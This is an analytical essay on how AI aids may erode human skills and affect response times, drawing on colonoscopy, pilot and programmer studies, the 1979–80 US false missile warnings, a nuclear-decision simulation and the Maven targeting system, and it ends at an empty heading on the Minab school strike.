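Neither Norwegian group showed a significant change from the first phase to the last. For the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced ones, the confidence interval only just rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish one. But AI did not help these doctors while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it.

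*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) provides further evidence against lasting harm. It followed 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese hospital over three years, half of them examined in rooms with AI, and found no decline in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the software. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the study's data, doctors without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors with it. The letter suggested that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. A warning officer could be distracted in the same way if software marked every minor heat source on her screen.

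Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

The number of examinations supports this explanation. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the period before AI and 34 in the period after, so they were still practising. If AI did cause the fall, it probably made them search less attentively rather than reducing what they were able to see. Romańczyk, who told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, also suspected over-reliance on AI.

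Even a temporary effect would be dangerous in a warning centre, because an aid could fail mid-shift, when the crew was most used to it and had no time to readjust. It is uncertain how likely this is. In a reply to letters about their work, the Polish researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

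### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Finding an adenoma is mostly a perceptual skill. Flying an airliner also requires the crew to plan ahead and work out the cause of strange readings. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested these abilities separately in a Boeing 747 simulator, using 16 airline pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew by hand, then navigated without the computer that normally tracks the route, and finally dealt with faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings.

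| Skill | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying on arrival | Left the assigned course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hand-flying on arrival | Missed the assigned altitude by over 300 feet | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Navigation | Set the wrong final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation | Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation | Took the wrong heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
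| Fault diagnosis | Did not compare a faulty altimeter with the others | 5 of 16 pilots |
| Fault diagnosis | Strayed from the assigned altitude because of it | 12 of 16 pilots |

Hand-flying was not perfect, especially speed control when pilots abandoned a landing. But only one pilot completed the unaided navigation without a serious error. When instruments failed, nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was. In the hardest test, the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots triggered the stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift. Half of the pilots triggered it four or more times.

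Every couple of minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The link between mind-wandering and errors is only a correlation among 16 people, but it fits Endsley's finding that people who hand over a task stop following it closely.

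The study has a serious gap: nobody had tested the pilots before they came to depend on automation, so they may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Better evidence of decline comes from a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

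In 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 faced a problem much like Casner's hardest test. They were crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, according to the French investigators' final report in 2012. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

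The investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude or for flying by hand there. They had never learned this skill, rather than losing it, because the autopilot almost always flew the aircraft at that height. The design of the stall warning also made the crew's task harder, because the warning stopped at very low measured speeds and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. More practice or a clearer warning might have saved the aircraft.

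### Programmers who never learned

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill. The 52 participants were programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

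In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100 times. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest difference was in finding errors in code, the skill someone needs to check a machine's work. The group without AI probably did better at this because they had made more mistakes and had to fix them.

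Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Four participants who had it write the code averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65. However, participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked the better questions. The quiz also came immediately after an exercise of about half an hour, so it is weak evidence of what professionals learn over months.

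Longer studies have found a similar problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 school students learning mathematics. Those who practised with a GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but then 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of 29 students who had used AI could not recall any line of their program at a later test, compared with 1 of 26 who had not. The students with AI had spent about half as long on one of the tasks, so less time looking at the code may explain part of the difference.

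These results are more worrying for workforce planners than the Polish result. An experienced endoscopist who stops searching carefully can start again, but a programmer who has never debugged Trio code has no earlier skill to recover.

### What warning crews might lose, and when

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform. Warning crews are an extreme case, since they have never had a real attack to learn from. But test flights, space launches and false alarms teach them what a launch looks like and what can imitate one.

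AI would probably start by taking over the perceptual work of spotting a plume in an infrared image and matching it to known missiles. Sánchez's review finds that, in medicine, AI has been most useful for this kind of task. In a large Swedish trial, breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that the review covers, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, although the model alone scored 92. Newer models may also take over more of this kind of reasoning.

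An officer might keep responsibility for the final judgement but lose the skills it depends on. If software filters out most false alarms before she sees them, she will get less practice at explaining them, and the ones that reach her will be those the software failed to catch. Better software would therefore leave her with fewer and harder cases.

These losses would happen at different speeds. Situation awareness can fade within a shift. The 1971 experiment suggests that unpractised procedures and mental tracking can deteriorate within four months. The slowest loss would come through staff turnover. If officers serve for three years and a third are replaced each year, then a year after the software arrives a third of them will never have worked without it, and after three years that will be true of all of them. Experienced instructors could delay the problem, but they would eventually leave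 too.

Ordinary performance figures would not show any of this, because the crew would still be using the software. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, makes the general point that two people can produce the same work with AI while differing in the skill they have acquired. A warning centre would need to test its officers without the aid, starting before it installs the software. It would need about 200 unaided readings before installation and 200 after to have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. Twenty officers could provide each set by reading ten images apiece.

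### Skills that can safely go

Some loss of skill is harmless. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The aircraft's computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that militaries can manage such reliance through testing, procedures and training.

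Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that the Polish endoscopists may have shifted their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as viewing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities that people need when AI is absent or misleading. The distinction between reallocating skill and losing it is useful, although the Polish study provides no evidence that the doctors improved at anything else.

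The catapult launch suits automation because it is nearly the same every time and the Navy can test the computer on thousands of launches. Calculating where a missile will land is similar, since it follows from known physics and engineers can check the result against test flights. Officers could lose the ability to do this calculation by hand without much danger. Losing the ability to read the raw infrared image would be more dangerous, because without that skill an officer's approval of an alert adds little.

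### Practising without the aid

The obvious remedy is to turn the machine off regularly. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work without AI and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Inside Science reports that some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the automation occasionally. Casner told the publication that pilots lose their reasoning and troubleshooting skills if they don't practise them.

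The evidence that such practice works is weaker than the advice suggests. None of these studies randomly assigned people to different amounts of unaided practice. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instruments in their regular training, and they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar faults. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas. More encouragingly, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) had beginners alternate between doing tasks with AI and changing code by hand. A week later, they did at least as well without AI as beginners who had never had it.

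The content of practice probably matters more than the hours spent on it. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should learn general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. She wrote that it was ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence". For a warning crew, that would mean exercises on problems that no checklist covers, followed by the kind of expert feedback Hawley wanted for Patriot crews.

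Supervisors would also have to make sure that the practice was unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway. A warning centre could hide the software's output, but it could not turn off its best detector during a real shift. An officer could instead record her own reading of each space launch or missile test before the software's assessment appears, while a colleague watches the full display. Rockets take off several times a week worldwide, so she would get regular practice on real data and soon learn whether she was right.

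Adding artificial errors to the live system would be a poor substitute. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers deliberately made it fail more often. In a warning centre, someone might also mistake a simulated missile for a real one, as the officer in Hawaii apparently did with a drill. Burga's proposal to show operators simulated AI failures is therefore better suited to training completely separate from the live network.

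Heng suggests that intelligence-sharing partnerships and links between agencies may reduce the risk of deskilling. An ally whose analysts still read raw data could give a useful second opinion to a crew that had lost that skill, if there was time to ask for one. This would help less at NORAD, where Americans and Canadians work in the same command and could come to depend on the same software.

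## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980: checking an alarm in minutes

On 9 November 1979, test data appeared on screens at several American command posts as a massive Soviet missile attack. Between 28 May and 6 June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced three more false warnings, and bomber crews twice started their engines. Officers found the errors within minutes because they could compare the computer displays with data directly from the satellites and radars. A crew that left all reading of this data to software might lose the ability to make that check. Declassified records show roughly how long the checks took, and a simple model shows how much having time for them matters.

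### Thousands of conferences, four of them serious

Four command posts shared missile warnings. NORAD's post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, processed most of the data. The others were the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system after the June alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how officers dealt with doubtful data. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders began to protect their forces. The next step, a missile attack conference,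 would have brought in the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held routine conferences about events such as harmless heat sources and changes to the sensors. They held a conference about a possible threat roughly every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980. There was one threat assessment conference for every 37 conferences about possible threats. NORAD also believed that faulty equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records.

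The first of the four serious alarms came on 3 October 1979. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had put him on a conference call at four that morning. A radar on the West Coast had reported that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. As NORAD repeated that it had "high confidence in the system", Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should have called in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling from orbit.

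In another case, on 15 March 1980, the Soviet navy fired four real missiles from around the Kuril Islands as part of its training. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### Test data on the live screens

Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a detailed account of the November alarm, which Odom passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. NORAD's crew did not at first recognise the attack as false and began the procedures for a mass raid.

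SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data that did not pass through NORAD's computers. Within 60 seconds, officers at both posts saw signs that did not fit a mass attack. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either.

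Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference found the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to state that there was no attack. The two figures may measure different steps.

By then ten fighters had taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defense secretary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. He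 was probably right about the bombers, because he readily told Carter that bombers had started their engines during the false alarm seven months later.

It is less clear who in the White House knew. Robert Gates, who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this episode to 9 November. Brown's report on that alarm doesn't mention it, and the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, fits the time of the call better.

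The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the November alarm and complained to Carter. Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* records that Brezhnev was troubled by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had been told. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, American diplomats meanwhile assured NATO allies that staff had recognised the data as false "almost immediately". That was true of the officers with direct sensor data, but it overstated how quickly NORAD's crew recognised the error.

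After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

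Test data was mistaken for real data twice more before the site was ready. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a simulated target from a new radar that was taken for a real one on 5 March, and a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia the next day. Officers spotted both errors at once, largely because they knew that a test was under way, whereas the crew in November had not been told of one.

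### A chip that wrote twos

NORAD continually sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a failing chip in the equipment that prepared these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The second lasted half an hour. Most of the timings below come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Department of Defense report from Brown to Carter.

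| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Between 12 and 32 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, and NORAD states that there is no attack |
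| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC phoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD's staff said they had no sign of any missiles. Their own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false numbers. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as already landed.

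The duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standing procedures required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off whenever such a conference was called. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The president's command aircraft had already taxied into position, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, but the Pentagon told its crew to wait.

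Carter saw the fact sheet two days later. He asked whether NORAD's two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the false display. Brzezinski (1980) answered in *Missile Warning Incident* that the systems were connected but apparently had not both failed. He could not say what had triggered the display.

On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. They got past a program installed after the earlier alarm, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time officers held a missile display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the warning. The SAC alert lasted 17 minutes. The episode seems not to have led to a threat assessment conference, although GAO counts it as one. Hart and Goldwater leave it off their list, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning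 of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says it stayed below that level.

NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending, so it added a screen that showed its outgoing messages. It also changed the filler message so it no longer resembled a warning, and the command posts opened a permanent voice line. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) records that NORAD's main warning computer was no longer the primary source for other command centres. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) describes a new rule under which SAC would normally wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning before alerting its bombers. The rule prevents needless alerts, but in a real attack the wait would use up some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape.

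Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In testimony in 1985, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because crews started engines before anyone had finished checking the data, but starting an engine is a long way from launching a weapon. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data. Brown similarly told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

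### When an alarm outlasts the decision window

Most false alarms end harmlessly because someone finds the error in time. *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), by Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott, treats a false alarm as dangerous if it is still unresolved when leaders can no longer delay a decision, and bases its estimate of the risk on such cases.

A simple version needs only three numbers. Let L be the number of serious false alarms a year, T the average number of minutes it takes to resolve one, and W the decision window in minutes. Assume that an unresolved alarm has the same chance of being resolved in each minute, however long it has already lasted. The share of alarms that last longer than the window is then e^(−W/T), where e is about 2.718, and so:

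unresolved alarms a year = L × e^(−W/T)

As an illustration, with 10 serious alarms a year, an average checking time of 2 minutes and a 10-minute window, about 0.07 alarms a year would go unresolved, or one every 15 years. Shortening the window to 6 minutes would raise the rate about sevenfold, to about 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If the average checking time were then halved to 1 minute, the rate would fall to about 0.025 a year, or one every 40 years.

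The historical record offers a rough check. NORAD began to network its warning systems in 1972, and by October 1980 officers had never held a missile attack conference. If every unresolved alarm would have led to one, the probability of eight years without any would be about 58 per cent at a rate of 0.07 unresolved alarms a year, and about 2 per cent at 0.5 a year. The six-minute example therefore looks too pessimistic as a description of the 1970s.

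### Weak points in the model

The result depends heavily on when an alarm counts as resolved. In November 1979 officers had strong doubts within a minute but needed about six to reach an official finding. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a threat assessment conference in June 1978 that took seven minutes to trace a warning to a computer mistake at a radar. If there are three serious alarms a year and a window of 10 minutes, an average checking time of 1 minute gives about 0.0001 unresolved alarms a year, while an average of 7 minutes gives about 0.7, roughly 5,000 times as many. If a president were told after five minutes that the warning was probably false but that officers were still checking, the result would fall somewhere between these two figures.

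The assumption of a constant chance per minute of finding the error is also doubtful, because some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose that nine of the ten alarms take 2 minutes on average to resolve and the tenth takes 20. With a 10-minute window, the expected number of unresolved alarms rises from 0.07 to about 0.67 a year, and the single hard alarm accounts for nine-tenths of it. The alarm of 3 October 1979 was hard to resolve because the radar was working and had detected a real object. Officers could not dismiss the warning by finding a broken part, so they waited for a second radar and kept track of the time.

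Alarms are also not independent of one another, although a simple count assumes they are. One chip caused all three false attack warnings in May and June 1980. Such clusters do not change the average number of alarms a year, but a second alarm soon after the first may look like confirmation. An alarm in one country can also lead another to raise its alert. According to the Archive's 2012 account, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, raise their own alert and start a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. In a crisis, both sides would watch more closely and have more forces ready to move.

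The model also does not include what leaders do when time runs out. The six-minute example would imply a mistaken launch about every 20 years if they launched in response to one unresolved alarm in ten, or about every 2,000 years if they did so for one in 1,000.

The evidence on this is mixed. In October 1979 an officer with only minutes to act chose not to pass on an unconfirmed warning. Odom thought that Carter could not have made a confident decision on the data available. But the warning came in peacetime and involved one supposed missile heading for the open sea. American war plans, by contrast, favoured acting quickly on a warning. The National Security Archive (2019) explains that planners wanted to destroy Soviet missile bases and command centres as soon as warning arrived, before they could be used. The scholar Bruce Blair, cited in the Archive's 2012 account, argued that safeguards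 weakened in the late 1970s as an option to launch under attack became part of those plans. Before that, leaders would have waited for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already landed.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler accounted for these human decisions explicitly. They estimated the rate of false alarms, the chance of a crisis, and the chance that leaders would launch in response to an alarm. Their estimates of the yearly risk of such a war range from well below 0.1 per cent to several per cent. Their method is more realistic than counting unresolved alarms, but its results are less certain because no leader has ever had to decide whether to launch in response to a convincing false alarm. The estimates are more useful for comparing changes to a warning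 system than for judging how likely an accidental war is.

### What AI could do to each number

AI could change the number of alarms, the time it takes to check them, and the time available to do so. These changes would have very different effects on the result.

| Example | Alarms a year | Checking time (minutes) | Window (minutes) | Unresolved alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
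| Half as many alarms | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Checks twice as fast | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.025 |
| Checks half as fast again as slow | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Half as many alarms, but slower checks | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Checks and window both halved | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Software that removes false tracks before anyone sees them would reduce the number of alarms, and the risk would fall in proportion. But the number could rise if AI let a command monitor more sensors or pursue fainter signals. Hart and Goldwater call this a continuing problem of balance, since a system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also detect many harmless events.

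Fewer alarms would also give officers less practice at checking them. In the first half of 1980, the command posts held about 12 missile display conferences a day. If most of these stopped, officers might take longer to check the remaining alarms. In the table, if the number of alarms halves but checking time rises from 2 to 3 minutes, more alarms are left unresolved than before.

The most important factor is how much time officers have to check an alarm. AI could help by testing each message against the raw sensor data as soon as it was sent, which would have immediately exposed the false 2s from the faulty chip. But if one AI system merged all the feeds and supplied every screen, officers would lose the separate sensor data they used to identify the errors in both years.

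AI can shorten the average checking time and still leave almost as many alarms unresolved. In the earlier example with one hard alarm in ten, suppose AI halves the checking time for the nine easy alarms but doesn't shorten it for the hard one. With a 10-minute window, the number of unresolved alarms falls only from about 0.67 to 0.61 a year. Buyers of such software should therefore ask how it handles the slowest cases, such as an alarm from a working sensor that has detected a real but harmless object.

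Faster AI software in a warning centre could lead planners to allow less time for checking an alarm, even though a missile's flight time would be unchanged. If checks take half as long but planners also halve the time allowed for them, the benefit of the faster checks disappears.

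## A simulated president and the Maven targeting system: does AI give more time or less?

Software that checks a missile warning faster gives the president more time only if nobody else uses up the minutes it saves. In a virtual-reality experiment, most people who played a president with minutes to decide fired nuclear weapons, but all the options they were given were ways of firing. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used an AI system called Maven to plan strikes much faster than before, and on the first day the military hit a school that its records listed as a naval building. Neither case involved AI in nuclear warning, but they show what people do when they have little time or when a machine saves them time.

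### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built the simulation and named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the president's code card. The Program on Science and Global Security, their partner at Princeton University, says they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024) describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations.

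In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes playing the president in a simulation. A siren went off in a virtual Oval Office, and an officer took him to the situation room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. At the same time, another voice was talking about his evacuation. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the aide carrying the nuclear "football" was trained to say nothing. A general warned him that he had 12 minutes and 44 seconds to decide, or he would lose all his land-based missiles. The aide then laid out three options.

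| Option | Targets | Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike on nuclear forces | Missile silos, main submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
| Full strike on nuclear forces | Nuclear forces more widely | 10 to 25 million |
| Wider strike | Also leadership and industries that sustain a war | 30 to 45 million |

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. Later figures for the share who launched differ. Riles says in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds did, while the Financial Times reported 90 per cent. The figures may cover different groups of participants or count delayed strikes differently. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed, which counts as using nuclear weapons but not as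 launch under attack.

Stress affected how much participants took in. Borger missed details because of the siren, and needed a few minutes to remember that a president could order someone to turn it off. When he asked whether hackers might have faked the attack, his aides could not rule it out. One asked how he would face the country if he did not respond. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and some picked an option just to get it over with. According to Riles, Weiner also found that people fell back on familiar language about protecting military assets instead of putting human survival first.

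The share of participants who launched is not a forecast of what presidents would do. Participants knew that nobody would die, and most had presumably never rehearsed the decision, though the researchers also found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the project, and this could have influenced choices such as the silent aide and the absent adviser. The published figures also include no comparison group that received the same warning but had an hour to decide, so they cannot show how much the short time mattered. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, which should let other researchers examine these questions.

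### Options that steer the choice

The three options did not include "do not launch", although a president can always choose it. Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test whether this omission matters. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when "do not launch" was listed. Many of those who switched to it would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They seem to have wanted not to launch, but did not think of rejecting all the options.

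Adding a more destructive option can make people more willing to choose a nuclear strike. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. Participants first chose between continuing a ground war and launching a nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in the other. Scientific American reports that when participants later chose again with both strikes available, those who had at first refused to strike often switched to the smaller one.

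Part of this change may be reasonable, because people who were first offered only the strike that killed 2 million people could not have chosen the smaller one. The change is harder to justify among people who had already rejected the smaller strike, since that strike was the same as before, though being asked twice might have suggested to them that the researchers wanted a different answer.

The list affected these people's choices even though they were answering an online questionnaire, without the pressure of a real crisis. More time would therefore not necessarily help a president who was given a badly designed list. If AI software drafts the options, its designers need to test which choices it leaves out and which it places side by side, as well as how fast it works.

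### Hurried people and automated advice

Experiments with automated aids have had mixed results on whether people rely more on a machine when they have less time. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 preprint, builds a similar effect of time pressure into a mathematical theory, in which stress and bias increase errors of judgement and more time to decide reduces them.

In *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), Stephen Rice and David Keller found, as expected, that people depended more on an automated aid when they were hurried. This can be sensible if, for example, someone's own accuracy falls from 85 to 65 per cent in a rush while the aid's stays at 80.

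Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey did not find that benefit in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022). Their volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for dangerous items, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, time pressure worsened performance both with and without an aid. When the advice came after they had inspected it, time pressure worsened performance only for people without an aid. In most cases, people with an aid still did worse than the aid would have alone, so they were probably overruling it too often rather than trusting it too much.

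In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate what share of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. AI advice improved their overall performance, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Unexpectedly, time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the mistakes larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's wrong answer.

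A president with five minutes may behave differently from someone with five seconds, because he can ask questions. Rieger and Manzey's results apply more closely to a warning officer, who might read an infrared image in seconds. They support having her record her own reading before she sees the software's, even when time is short, although this would use some of the minutes the software saves.

### Planning strikes with Maven

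The Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike in one program by clicking and dragging, and work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a stronger claim, that AI tools can turn such work "into seconds". The two claims may refer to different tasks, such as sorting data and planning a whole strike.

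*Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reports that about 20 people in the corps using Maven could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares exercises with a real war, so it probably overstates the reduction in staff. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people divided these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and less if a second person checked each one.

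The Iran war was Maven's largest test. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure does not show how many suggestions people rejected.

### The school in Minab

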